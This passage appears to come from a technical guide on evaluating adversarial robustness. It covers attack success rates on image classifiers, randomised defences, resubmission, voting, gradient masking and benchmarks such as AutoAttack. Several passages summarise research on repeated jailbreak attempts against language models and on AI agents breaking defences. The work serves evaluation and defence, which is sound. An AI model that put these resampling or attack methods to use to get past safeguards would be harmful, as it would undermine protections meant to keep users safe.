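Two of the five ImageNet networks in the study had a class with a score of 0.000. A picture scores zero when the network mislabels it, so before any attack these networks must have either mislabeled nearly every picture in that class or labeled it correctly by only a tiny margin. This problem could easily fail to show up in an ASR, so a table of results by class needs clean accuracy next to each ASR.

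### A worked example with ten classes

Suppose a classifier has ten classes, and a test uses 1,000 images from each that the classifier labels correctly before the attack. At a budget of 8/255, the attack succeeds on 950 images from one class and 1,050 from the other nine combined. The overall ASR is 20% (2,000 of 10,000 images), but it is 95% for that one class and averages about 11.7% for the others.

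The average of 20% is the right forecast if attacked pictures arrive from all ten classes equally often. It is wrong for most other mixtures. If only 1% of the attacked pictures come from the weak class, the rate is 12.5%, and if half of them do, it is 53%. A reader who has the rates by class can work out the figure for any mixture:

$$\text{ASR}=\sum_k w_k\,\text{ASR}_k$$

where *w<sub>k</sub>* is the share of attacked pictures that come from class *k*. A reader who has only the 20% can't.

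The overall rate also depends on how many images of each class the classifier gets right before the attack. If it had got only 500 images of the weak class right, and the attack had succeeded on 475 of them, the ASR for that class would still be 95%, but the overall rate would fall to 1,525 of 9,500, or 16%. The classifier would look more resistant because it had become worse at recognising one class.

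The worst-class figure of 95% is appropriate if the attacker can choose the class or if the weak class is the one that matters. For a system that screens luggage, good results on umbrellas would not make up for a 95% ASR on knives. But the figure doesn't describe typical performance, and with many classes it partly reflects chance. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so one image changes a class's ASR by at least two points, and the worst of 1,000 classes will usually look worse than it really is.

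Neither number measures how close the attack came to succeeding on the other pictures. With a deterministic classifier and a fixed attack, the attack either succeeds or fails on each picture at 8/255, so the tester has to record a more detailed result, such as the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on each picture. The last row of the table uses invented results of this kind.

| What the report gives | Result | What a reader can learn from it |
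|---|---|---|
| Average over pictures | 20% | The expected rate if all classes are attacked equally |
| Worst class | 95% | The rate if the attacker picks the class |
| Distribution over pictures | 5% fall at 1/255, 12% at 4/255, 20% at 8/255, 60% at 12/255 | How many pictures are very easy, and how fast the rate would rise with a larger budget |

Here, only the distribution row shows that the ASR would triple if the attacker could change each pixel value by twelve levels instead of eight.

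### One budget or a curve

Recording the smallest successful budget for each picture gives the ASR at every budget at once. If ε<sub>i</sub> is that smallest budget for picture *i*, and *C* is the number of pictures that the classifier first got right, then

$$\text{ASR}(\varepsilon)=\frac{\text{number of pictures with }\varepsilon_i\le\varepsilon}{C}$$

Some attacks search directly for the smallest change that works. For attacks that need a fixed budget, Dong and his co-authors narrowed it down by repeatedly halving the range of possible budgets. If the attack works at 8/255, for example, the tester tries 4/255, and if that fails, 6/255.

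A curve is worth the extra computing because two defences can change places along it. Suppose defences A and B label the same pictures correctly before an attack, and the attack then gives these ASRs:

| Budget | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 5% | 20% |
| 4/255 | 10% | 30% |
| 8/255 | 60% | 40% |
| 16/255 | 95% | 70% |

Defence A looks better at 4/255 and defence B looks better at 8/255, so the right choice depends on how large a change the attacker can make. Testing at only one of these limits would miss this, and averaging the four rows hides it because the averages are nearly equal (42.5% for A and 40% for B).

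Dong and colleagues found such a reversal between two kinds of adversarial training, PGD-AT and TRADES. Under an iterated gradient attack with a budget of 8/255, the TRADES network labelled 56.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and the PGD-AT network 48.3%. TRADES was still ahead at about 13/255 (0.05 of the brightness range) but behind at about 38/255 (0.15). A change of 38 levels is easy to see, so this reversal matters only if the attacker doesn't need to hide the alteration.

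Their figures also show two defences swapping rank at smaller budgets. For each defence, they list the budget at which the same attack brings accuracy down to half. It was 0.018 for RSE, which adds random noise inside the network, and 0.016 for Convex, which trains a network to have provable resistance. Between those two budgets, a little over 4/255, RSE was therefore more accurate. At 8/255, Convex was more accurate, with 34.3% against 23.5% for RSE. RSE had much higher clean accuracy, 86.1% against 66.3%, but lost it faster as the budget grew.

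Attacks can also have similar success rates at one budget and different rates at another. Suya, Suri and colleagues report that nearly all the attacks they tested on ordinary networks reached almost 100% success with a large enough budget. When the budget was halved from 16/255 to 8/255, some fell below 60%. They recommend including harder tests, such as small budgets, targeted attacks and networks with adversarial training, because a test on which every attack succeeds can't show which is best.

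In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) reduced each attack's curve to one number. They combined parts of known attacks into 576 different ones and recorded the lowest accuracy that any of them achieved at each budget. They then ranked each attack by the area between its own curve and the curve of these lowest accuracies. An attack's performance depended heavily on the dataset, the threat model and whether the network had adversarial training. The area is convenient for sorting hundreds of attacks, but it can hide the fact that two curves cross, just as the average of the four rows did above, so a buyer choosing between two defences should look at the curves.

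### Query limits and feedback

A black-box attacker can also submit only a limited number of images, or queries, while searching for one that works. A curve of ASR against queries shows the success rate at each limit. The curve depends on what the system returns. According to Suya, Suri and their co-authors, with 10,000 queries the best attack using only the label succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks using the scores for every class almost always succeeded. A report should therefore state what the system returns as well as the query limit.

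Attacks with the same final ASR can need very different numbers of queries. In one comparison, the Square Attack fooled the classifier on every picture, using an average of 2,317 queries. A second attack had access to four substitute networks. It first tried altered pictures made on those networks and used the Square Attack only where they failed. It also succeeded on every picture, but with an average of 117 queries. A system that blocks users after a few hundred queries might stop many attempts using the Square Attack alone, but few using the combined attack.

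The attacker's access can matter more than the budget. Against the RSE network at 8/255, the gradient attack reduced accuracy to 23.5%, an ASR of about 73%. NES, which estimates the gradient from the scores the network returns, reduced accuracy only to 79.7%, an ASR of about 7%. Dong and colleagues think the randomness in the network's answers made those estimates useless. NES's low ASR under these conditions therefore gives little reason to expect other attacks to fail.

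### Whether the attacker may choose the picture

Some attackers need the attack to work on one particular picture. Someone trying to get a specific banned photograph past a filter gains nothing if the attack works on a different one. Other attackers, such as a spammer with hundreds of advertisements, need it to work on only one picture from a large collection.

An average ASR can badly understate the danger from the second kind of attacker. If 20% of pictures fall and the attacker tries ten different ones chosen at random, the chance that at least one works is

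$$1-(1-0.20)^{10}\approx 89\%$$

In the ten-class example, an attacker who knew about the weak class could choose two images from it and have a more than 99% chance of succeeding on at least one.

The attacker can do even better by working out which pictures are easy before sending any queries. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) combined substitute networks with a method for ranking the starting pictures, so that the attacker queries the most promising ones first. They report that this reliably finds adversarial examples with only a handful of queries. To measure the risk from such an attacker, a tester should let the attack choose from a pool of pictures, record whether it gets at least one success within the query limit, and repeat this with many separate pools. This gives a success rate per pool, which should not be compared with a rate per picture.

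## Repeating the attack on the same image

An attacker who has only one image can submit it repeatedly. This doesn't help against a deterministic classifier, but against a randomised defence, an image that fails on the first try may succeed on the fourth. The attacker only needs to see the label returned each time, and doesn't need to know how the system works or search for a better image.

Repeating an attack is most useful when each try takes little effort and one success is enough. Someone trying to log in with a doctored photograph of a face, or to get a banned picture past an upload filter, loses little by failing a few times first.

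### Three rates from one probability

Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the per-image success probability of altered image *i* in the test set. For a deterministic classifier, *p<sub>i</sub>* is always 0 or 1.

If the attacker submits each of *n* images once, the expected share of successes is the average of these probabilities:

$$\text{single-try rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i$$

Now suppose the attacker submits each image *k* times. One try fails with probability 1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*. If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next, all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*k*</sup>. In every other case at least one try works, so

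$$\text{at-least-once rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

If each try on an image succeeds with probability *p* = 0.3, for example, all three tries fail with probability 0.7³, or about 34%, so the attacker succeeds about 66% of the time. This calculation has to be done for each image before averaging across images, because putting the average single-try rate into the formula gives the right answer only when every image has the same *p*.

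The defender can also use repetition. In a majority vote, the system runs its random procedure *m* times on each submission and answers with the most common label. If *m* is odd and all the wrong runs agree on one wrong label, the vote goes wrong when more than half of the runs do:

$$v_m(p)=\sum_{j=(m+1)/2}^{m}\binom{m}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{m-j}$$

The majority-vote rate is the average of *v<sub>m</sub>*(*p<sub>i</sub>*) over the images. When the wrong runs are split among several labels, the true label can win with fewer than half of the votes, so the formula gives an upper limit on the rate.

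### Three systems with the same single-try rate

Suppose three systems all have a single-try rate of 10%. In the first, every image has *p* = 0.1. In the second, half of the images have *p* = 0.2 and the attack never works on the rest. In the third, the attack always works on a tenth of the images and never on the others.

| Rate | Every image at 0.1 | Half at 0.2, half at 0 | A tenth at 1, the rest at 0 |
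|---|---|---|---|
| Single try | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| At least once in 2 tries | 19% | 18% | 10% |
| At least once in 10 tries | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| At least once in 100 tries | over 99.9% | 50% | 10% |
| Majority vote over 11 runs, one submission | 0.03% | 0.6% | 10% |

These systems get the same score in a test with one try per image. With ten tries, the attacker breaks about two thirds of the images in the first system and no new ones in the third. In general, if the single-try success rate is *a*, the share of images broken at least once in *k* tries can be anywhere from *a* to 1 − (1 − *a*)<sup>*k*</sup>. It is highest when all images are equally vulnerable, and lowest when the attack either always works or never works on any given image.

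Voting across repeated runs reverses the ranking of the three systems. The first system is the worst against a persistent attacker, but voting nearly eliminates its errors because each image fails in at most a small share of runs. Voting does not change the third system's results.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found such a reversal between two jailbreaks on the language model GPT-4.1-mini in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. The jailbreak that makes random changes to the wording of a request had the lower success rate with one try per request, but had the higher one by the fifteenth try.

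Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how the spread of *p* produces such differences. They analyzed repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that all *k* attempts fail shrank exponentially, as (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> predicts. The average over all requests usually shrank much more slowly, roughly as *k*<sup>−*b*</sup> for some constant *b*, because a few requests had a tiny *p* and resisted thousands of attempts. If *b* is 0.5, for instance, ten times as many attempts reduce the share of unbroken requests only by a factor of about three. The researchers prove that this pattern appears only when enough of the probabilities lie close to zero. One model, Llama 3 8B, didn't follow the pattern, and the attack eventually worked on it for every request.

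Image defences can also have a wide spread. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) ran DiffPure, a well-known form of diffusion purification, ten times on each attacked CIFAR-10 image. For 46.3% of the images, some runs gave the right label and others a wrong one. The third system in the table, where the attack on each image either always works or never does, would therefore be a poor model of DiffPure.

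DiffPure's average accuracy on unaltered pictures was 91.0%, but it labelled only 76.6% of them correctly in all ten runs, so the other 23.4% got at least one wrong label without any attack. A report that gives an at-least-once rate for attacked images should also give that rate for clean images, or readers may blame the attack for errors that the defence makes by itself. Counting only initially correct images also needs care, because the defence may label a picture correctly in one run and not in the next. A tester could keep the pictures that a majority vote over repeated clean runs gets right, and should state that choice.

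### What voting does to each image

A vote pushes each image towards always right or always wrong, depending on which side of one half its *p* lies. These figures again assume that all the wrong runs agree on one label:

| Chance that one run is wrong | Chance that a vote of 11 is wrong | Chance that a vote of 101 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03% | almost 0% |
| 0.3 | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 0.4 | 25% | 2% |
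| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 75% | 98% |
| 0.7 | 92% | over 99.99% |

An attacker can also resubmit an image to a system that uses voting. The at-least-once formula still applies, but with the chance that the majority is wrong in place of *p*. In the second example system, ten submissions break about 5.5% of the images with a vote of 11, compared with 45% without the vote. A larger vote reduces the gain from resubmitting, but it also lets an attacker who raises *p* above one half succeed nearly every time.

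The best-known defence that votes is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe how it labels a picture:

1. Make *n* copies of the picture and add fresh random noise to each.
2. Classify every copy with an ordinary network, which its developers have trained on noisy pictures.
3. Count the labels and take the two most common.
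4. Test whether the lead could be luck, by asking how often a fair coin would split those votes at least as unevenly.
5. Return the leading label if that chance is below a limit such as 0.1%, and otherwise abstain.

With 100 copies and votes for only two classes, the leader needs at least 67 votes. The procedure then has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a label other than the one that would win with unlimited copies. That label may still be wrong, because the test only guards against an unlucky draw of noise. (Smoothing can also provide a certificate, a proof that no change below a certain size alters the winning label.)

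The procedure takes extra computing time and sometimes abstains. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues found that it abstained on 12% of ordinary pictures with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. They point out that an attacker can force abstentions by bringing two classes close to a tie. A tester therefore has to decide whether an abstention counts as a success for the attacker. It probably should if the system lets unlabelled pictures through, and probably shouldn't if a person checks them.

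Diffusion purification normally runs once per picture. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, argue for running it several times and taking a majority vote. Under the same kind of attack on 256 CIFAR-10 pictures, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 17% when one misclassification in ten runs counted as a failure and 39% when the majority of the ten runs decided the result. They also reject the single-try average, because a few fragile pictures can dominate it. But that average is still the right forecast for an attacker who gets one try at each picture.

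Wang and colleagues agree that voting reduces the risk from resubmission, but they object that running a slow purification many times takes a lot of computing. They also argue that voting makes the defence behave more like a deterministic one, which may remove whatever protection the randomness gave.

### The nag factor

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that a defender might do better without randomness, because it lets attackers retry. They call the attacker's advantage the "nag factor", a term from research on children who keep asking their parents for something until they get it.

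Their argument compares a randomised defence with a copy that always uses the same random numbers, which a developer can make by resetting the random seed before each image. On a single try the two should be equally accurate on average, because the copy's noise is one random draw that is reused. The probability that the randomised version labels an image correctly on all *k* tries is (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, which falls as *k* grows unless *p* is 0 or 1. The copy's result stays the same however often the attacker resubmits the image.

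Lucas and colleagues state this inequality for each image, but it holds only on average. For an image with *p* = 0.1, the randomised version has a 35% chance of being right ten times in a row. The copy has a 90% chance of having a good seed, which makes it right every time. With a bad seed it is wrong every time, and the randomised version would have been safer for this image. Averaged over many images or many possible seeds, the copy does better, by 90% to 35% in this example.

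They tested the argument on randomised smoothing. They took CIFAR-10 test pictures, apparently without adversarial changes, made 100,000 noisy copies of each, and classified every copy. They randomly divided the resulting labels into groups of *n* and took the most common label in each group as one answer from the defence. With *n* = 100, this gave 1,000 answers per picture, and they estimated *p* as the share of wrong answers. From these estimates they calculated how many pictures the defence would label correctly on every try as the number of tries grew.

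The fixed-seed version always gave the same answer for a given picture, so its accuracy stayed constant over repeated tries, while the randomised version's accuracy fell with each extra try. The randomised version was less robust for every number of noisy copies they tested, including the 100 that Cohen and colleagues had used. The problem was worse with fewer copies, because an answer based on one noisy copy varies much more than a vote of 100.

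This experiment tests only resubmission. A fixed seed might still make it easier to find an effective altered picture in the first place, so Lucas and colleagues also ran gradient attacks on fixed and random versions of three defences. For smoothing, the two versions had about the same robust accuracy when the vote used five or more copies. The two versions also gave nearly identical results for a defence that cleans pictures with an energy-based model, a network that scores how natural a picture looks.

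DiffPure depended partly on its randomness. Its robust accuracy was 67% with one fixed seed, 83% when it alternated between two seeds, and 88% with three, the same as the original DiffPure. The researchers concluded that most of the protection comes from the cleaning and not from the randomness, since 67% is about three quarters of 88%. All these figures come from one attack, A-PGD, an automatically tuned version of projected gradient descent. Later researchers measured much lower accuracy for DiffPure with stronger attacks, so the proportion may not hold.

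Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave the attacker the exact random values the defence would use, as if the attacker had learned its seed. A version of purification that adds random noise only at the start, then cleans the picture deterministically, lost almost all its resistance once the attacker knew that noise. A second version, which also adds noise during the cleaning, kept a significant part of its resistance when the attacker knew only the first noise, but lost most of it when the attacker knew all the noise.

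The two papers may conflict less than they seem. Lucas and colleagues describe the first noise as DiffPure's only random part, whereas Liu and colleagues treat the noise during cleaning as random too. If that later noise still varied in the fixed-seed test, the 67% would resemble the result for the second version with only its first noise known. The two papers also used different attacks, so this explanation is a guess.

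The main risk to a defender of fixing the seed is that an attacker may discover it and optimise an image against that exact noise. Lucas and colleagues accept that smoothing loses its certificate when the seed is fixed and known. Keeping the seed secret helps only partly. Randomness can hinder attacks that learn from repeated queries, as it apparently did for NES against the RSE network in the previous section, and a fixed seed removes that obstacle even if it stays secret. Any image file that fools the classifier once will also keep fooling it until the operator changes the seed.

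A developer could instead calculate the seed from the file, or store the answer for each file and reuse it. Resubmitting an identical file then returns the same answer, but the attacker can change one pixel by one brightness level and get a new draw of noise with practically the same picture.

### Lockouts and dependent tries

The simplest response to a persistent attacker is to limit the number of tries. Wang and colleagues give the example of laboratories that use face recognition at the door and allow up to five attempts. With five tries, the at-least-once rates for the three example systems would be 41%, 34% and 10%. These rates are lower than with ten tries, but the first system's is still four times its single-try rate.

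Kassis and colleagues object that many systems can't limit the number of tries. Filters for spam, phishing or images of child abuse often keep no record linking one submission to the next, so the sender can retry as often as they like. Even if a system limits each account to five tries, an attacker with 20 accounts has 100. A tester should base *k* on how many tries the attacker could really make, including with extra accounts.

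All these calculations assume that the tries are independent. Suppose a server draws a new seed only once an hour and uses it for every request in that hour. Submitting the same file ten times in that hour then gives ten identical results, so in the first example system the attack succeeds 10% of the time instead of 65%. This protects the system only against attackers who can't wait, because submitting the file once an hour for ten hours brings the rate back to 65%.

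A tester can check for such links by looking at the order of the results. If a file succeeds in 30 of 100 submissions and the submissions are independent, both should succeed in about 9% of neighbouring pairs. A much higher share suggests that the random numbers persist from one submission to the next, and the tester should repeat the test with longer gaps between submissions.

The formula can also underestimate how often an attacker succeeds, because a real attacker may change the image after each failure to search for a version that works. The chance of success may then rise from one try to the next, in which case the at-least-once rate for identical files is only a lower bound on what that attacker can achieve.

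### How many trials each image needs

A tester can run *N* trials on an image to estimate the chance that it survives all *M* resubmissions. Wang and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is correct on average whatever *p* is, exists only if *N* is at least *M*. An unbiased estimate of the at-least-once rate for ten tries therefore requires at least ten trials on each image.

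An estimate from one trial can take only two values, one for a success and one for a failure, so its average is a straight line when plotted against *p*. The chance of surviving two tries is (1 − *p*)², which is a curve, so no straight line matches it everywhere. In general, the average of an estimate from *N* trials is a polynomial in *p* of degree at most *N*, so it can't match (1 − *p*)<sup>*M*</sup>, which has degree *M*, for every *p* when *N* is less than *M*.

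When *N* is large enough and *s* of the trials succeeded, the unbiased estimate is

$$\widehat{(1-p)^M}=\binom{N-s}{M}\bigg/\binom{N}{M}$$

This is the share of all possible selections of *M* trials that contain no success. Suppose an attack succeeds in 2 of 20 trials and the tester wants to know the chance of surviving ten. The formula gives 24%. Estimating *p* as 2/20 and calculating 0.9<sup>10</sup> gives 35%, which makes the defence look safer. This shortcut overestimates the chance of survival on average, and the error is worst with few trials. With only one trial per image, it gives the single-try accuracy, which would be 90% for images with *p* = 0.1, although the true chance of surviving ten tries is 35%.

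Wang and colleagues tested how the number of trials per image affects the shortcut's estimate for the five attempts in the face-recognition example. With one trial, the shortcut seriously underestimated the attacker's chances, and with two, its estimates varied widely from test to test. With five or more, the estimates were stable and close to the reference value.

A hundred trials per image would be enough to estimate the risk from 100 tries, but an attacker on an unprotected filter might make thousands. A tester can go further only by assuming something about how *p* varies between images. Feng and colleagues assume that it follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and that tries are independent. They fit the curve to the number of successes for each harmful request and extrapolate with

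$$\text{ASR}_{N}\approx 1-(1-\text{ASR}_{n})\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here *n* is the number of tries in the test, *N* is the larger number of tries we want a prediction for, and α is a constant from the fit that is small when many requests are very hard to break. With α = 0.4 and a success rate of 60% after 100 tries, the predicted rate after 1,000 tries is 84%. In tests on language models, predictions for 1,000 tries based on 100 were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

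The assumption would fail for the second example system, whose true rate stops at 50%. A Beta distribution has no group of images with *p* exactly zero, so the predicted rate always climbs towards 100%. With an image defence, the attack may well fail on some images whatever noise is drawn. A tester who extrapolates should first check the method on the existing data, for example by predicting the rate at 100 tries from the first 20.

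Testers also have to run the repeated trials after the attack has finished. Kassis and colleagues ran the defence ten times at every step of a search with up to 100 steps, and in the stricter count, the attack succeeded if any run at any step gave a wrong label. Each image therefore had up to 1,000 chances to be misclassified, so the 17% accuracy doesn't measure the chance that the defence labels a finished image correctly all ten times it is resubmitted. To measure that, a tester has to save the final image and run it through the defence again with new random numbers.

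### Counting only attacks that work every time

Some researchers count in the opposite way. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) argue that published success rates for jailbreaks are too high because a lucky result counts as much as a reliable one. They count a jailbreak as successful only if all *k* evaluations of it come out as harmful. With independent tries, one item passes with probability *p<sup>k</sup>*, so the rate is

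$$\text{every-time rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i^{\,k}$$

This rate falls as *k* grows, and with ten tries it is practically zero for the first two example systems and 10% for the third. The at-least-once rate rises instead. The first system's success rate after ten tries can therefore be 65% or almost zero, depending on the convention.

In experiments with four jailbreaks and five language models, going from one evaluation to ten lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop came from the AI model that judged whether the answers were harmful. When that judge answered without random sampling, the rates for one and ten evaluations were identical. The result is therefore mainly a warning about unreliable judges, and it wouldn't carry over directly to image classifiers, which need no such judge.

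The every-time rate is useful when an attacker must succeed on every try, such as someone who has to pass the same check every day without raising an alarm. It is the wrong measure for a login or an upload filter, where one success in ten tries is enough. A tester who records how many trials succeeded for each image can calculate the every-time, single-try and at-least-once rates from the same data.

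## Making the attack strong enough to trust a low rate

A low attack success rate can mean that a classifier is hard to fool or that the tester's attack was weak. For a deterministic classifier, the measured rate is only a lower bound:

$$\text{ASR of the attack used}\;\le\;\text{ASR of the best possible attack}$$

More random testing hardly narrows the gap. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random tries. A million random tries would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but someone looking for it might find it quickly.

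With a randomised defence, the measured rate can also be too high, because an attack may be counted as a success when it worked on one draw of the noise but would fail on most others.

### Attacks designed for the defence

To build an adaptive attack, the tester works out why existing attacks might fail against a particular defence and then designs around that reason. Carlini and colleagues say that tests without an adaptive attack are of very limited use, even if they include the best standard attacks, because researchers tuned those attacks on older defences. The tester should assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. The defender may still keep a small secret, such as fresh random numbers, that is easy to replace and that nobody can work out by sending queries.

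A defence can stop a standard attack without making the classifier any harder to fool. Suppose a developer multiplies all of a network's scores by 1,000 before converting them to probabilities. This doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so every label stays the same and every adversarial example still works. But the computer now rounds the top class's probability to exactly 1 on nearly every picture. For correctly labelled pictures, the loss and its gradient are then zero, so projected gradient descent (PGD) has no direction to follow. The ASR could fall from 80% to almost nothing. An attacker who knows about the multiplication can bring it back to 80% by undoing the multiplication, or by replacing the loss with the gap between the true class's score and the next highest.

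Gradient masking, where a defense hides the gradients an attack needs, often happens by accident. MimicDiffusion, a form of diffusion purification, builds a new picture out of pure noise and uses the submitted picture only to steer the process. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67%. Kassis and colleagues point out that the steering uses gradients, so an attacker needs gradients of gradients, which standard software leaves out unless the user asks for them. With those included, accuracy fell to 25.78% under a majority vote of 128 runs, and to 2.73% when a single wrong run counted as a failure.

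Some defences include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding every pixel to one of a few levels. A common workaround, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), runs the step normally but computes the gradient as if the step had left the picture unchanged. This is reasonable if the step changes the picture little, but it can be a poor substitute for the real gradient when that is available. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, tested a picture-cleaning defence called DISCO both ways. DISCO kept 47% accuracy under BPDA and 0% when they computed the gradient through the defence.

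One sign of gradient masking is that an attack that doesn't use gradients succeeds more often than one that does. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if the Square Attack succeeds on 30% of images and PGD on 10%, the tester needs to fix the PGD attack. Carlini and colleagues also recommend making adversarial examples on an undefended copy of the network and trying them on the defended one.

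These comparisons are less informative for randomised defences, which tend to defeat gradient-free attacks as well. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran three query-based attacks on DiffPure in *ADBM*, using photographs of house numbers. DiffPure's accuracy stayed above 92%, compared with 93.9% without an attack. In a similar set-up, Lee and Kim's gradient attack reduced it to 34%. The high figure may be a fair forecast for an attacker who can only send queries, but not for one who has a copy of the system.

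### Checking that the search worked

Even a well-designed attack can stop too early or start from a bad point. Extra random starts raise the chance of finding a working change, much as retries do against a randomised defence, but they need only more computing time. Carlini and colleagues say that earlier work found ten or more starts effective.

The tester can check whether an attack uses enough steps by doubling the number and seeing whether the success rate rises. Mądry and colleagues' network lost another four points of accuracy when PGD ran for twenty steps instead of seven, so seven were too few. According to Carlini and colleagues, the success rate of white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet pictures at 8/255 generally levels off within 100 to 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. Once the rate levels off, more steps of the same attack add little,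 but a different attack may still succeed more often.

Varying the budget provides another check. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the success rate should never fall as the budget grows. At half the brightness range, the attacker can turn every picture the same grey, so a classifier with ten equally common classes can get at most 10% right. With no limit, the attacker can swap the picture for one from another class, so success must reach 100% unless the classifier gives every picture the same label.

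Suppose a tester measures an ASR of 15% at 8/255 and only 40% with no limit on the perturbation. With no limit, success is possible on every picture, so failing on 60% of them proves that something is wrong, and the 15% is no evidence of security. Even an ASR of 100% with no limit would not have proved the attack strong at 8/255.

Testers can catch other mistakes by running the same attack on an undefended network, where it should succeed nearly every time, and on a defence that researchers have already broken. If several attacks pass these checks, testers should count a picture as successfully attacked when any of them works on it. Carlini and colleagues warn against treating their advice as a checklist, since a useless defence could pass every item.

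### Averaging over randomness, and switching it off

A randomised defence gives the attacker a different gradient each time, and a step that helps against one draw of noise may not help against the next. The usual remedy, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), runs the defence several times at every step and follows the average gradient:

$$g=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L\big(f(\phi_j(x)),y\big)$$

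Here φ<sub>j</sub> is the defence with its *j*-th draw of random numbers, *f* is the classifier and *m* is the number of draws. Averaging over *m* draws divides the random error by √*m*, which is about 4.5 for 20 draws.

The number of draws can change the result considerably. When Liu and colleagues attacked DiffPure with 20 steps of PGD, its accuracy was 69.04% with one draw per step and 55.96% when they averaged ten. Its clean accuracy was 89.26%, so the ASR rose from about 23% to 37% with no change to the defence or the perturbation budget.

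Before averaging anything, the tester should switch off the defence's randomness. Carlini and colleagues advise fixing one set of random values, letting the attacker use it, and checking that the attack succeeds. If it still fails, randomness can't be the reason, and the attack probably has a fault. Once it works, the tester can restore the randomness gradually and watch the success rate fall. The rate with fixed values is only a check on the attack and doesn't predict how the defence will perform in use.

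### AutoAttack, RobustBench and AttackBench

Most researchers run AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020, instead of writing a new attack for each network. It combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes and use different losses, a search for the smallest change that works, and the gradient-free Square Attack. AutoAttack succeeds on a picture if any of the four fools the network. This variety protects against some kinds of masking. It handles the multiplied scores above, for example, because one of the losses doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

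AutoAttack suits deterministic classifiers much better than randomised ones. Its code counts a picture as a success and stops working on it after a single wrong label, a flaw that Liu and colleagues discuss in an appendix. If a randomised defence mislabels an altered picture in only 2% of runs, it has about an 87% chance of doing so at least once in 100 checks. After that one mistake, AutoAttack would stop with a picture that fails on 98% of later submissions, although a longer search might have raised its success probability to 60% or 90%.

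AutoAttack stops searching at the first wrong label, which can bias a test of a randomised defence in either direction. Its own count includes lucky successes, so the defence looks weaker than it is. Running each finished picture through the defence once more removes most of those successes, but the defence then looks stronger than it is because the search ended too soon. A better procedure keeps searching after the first wrong label, saves the most promising picture and judges it on fresh random draws.

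RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It avoids this problem by ranking only networks that always give the same output for the same picture, have usable gradients, and don't run an optimisation procedure while classifying. DiffPure doesn't qualify, so anyone who claims it "beats the leaderboard" is comparing results from two different kinds of test.

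Networks with adversarial training show what good scores look like. The strongest one in Li and colleagues' comparison, from 2023, was trained on about 50 million generated pictures. It labelled 93.25% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and 70.72% under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an ASR of about 24% among the pictures it had labelled correctly before the attack. That score applies only to ℓ∞ budgets. The same network labelled 28.98% of pictures correctly under an ℓ2 budget of 1, and 8.48% under an ℓ1 budget of 12.

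An attack's name doesn't guarantee its strength, because the same method can have many implementations. AttackBench (Cinà and colleagues) compares 102 attacks on nine networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. It limits every attack to the same amount of computation and records the smallest successful change to each image. It then combines the best results from all the attacks into one curve of accuracy against the size of change allowed, and scores each attack by how close its own curve comes to that one. On CIFAR-10, one library's version of A-PGD, which is part of AutoAttack, scored 90.9%, while another library's scored 26%.

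Differences as small as the number of restarts or the choice of loss caused such gaps. A report should therefore name the library and version as well as the attack. AttackBench can't reveal what every attack in its collection misses, because its best curve comes from those same attacks. It also uses general-purpose attacks, so a high score doesn't make an attack suitable for an unusual defence.

Writing an adaptive attack takes expert work, and few people do it. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing defences, only one paper re-tested earlier defences. AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark from 2025, measures whether AI agents can break published defences on their own. As agents get better at this, testers will have less reason to assume that an attacker lacks the skill or patience to write an adaptive attack.

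### DiffPure's accuracy from 2022 to 2025

Five teams tested DiffPure on the same kind of pictures, with the same classifier, and published very different results. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure and reported the first figure in the table. All rows but the last use a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Source | Attack | What counts as correct | Robust accuracy |
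|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, indirect gradients | One run | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, gradients through a shortened defence | One run | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues | PGD, gradients through the full defence | One run | 45.83% |
| Wang and colleagues | DiffHammer | Average of ten runs | 42.54% |
| Wang and colleagues | DiffHammer | All ten runs right | 22.66% |
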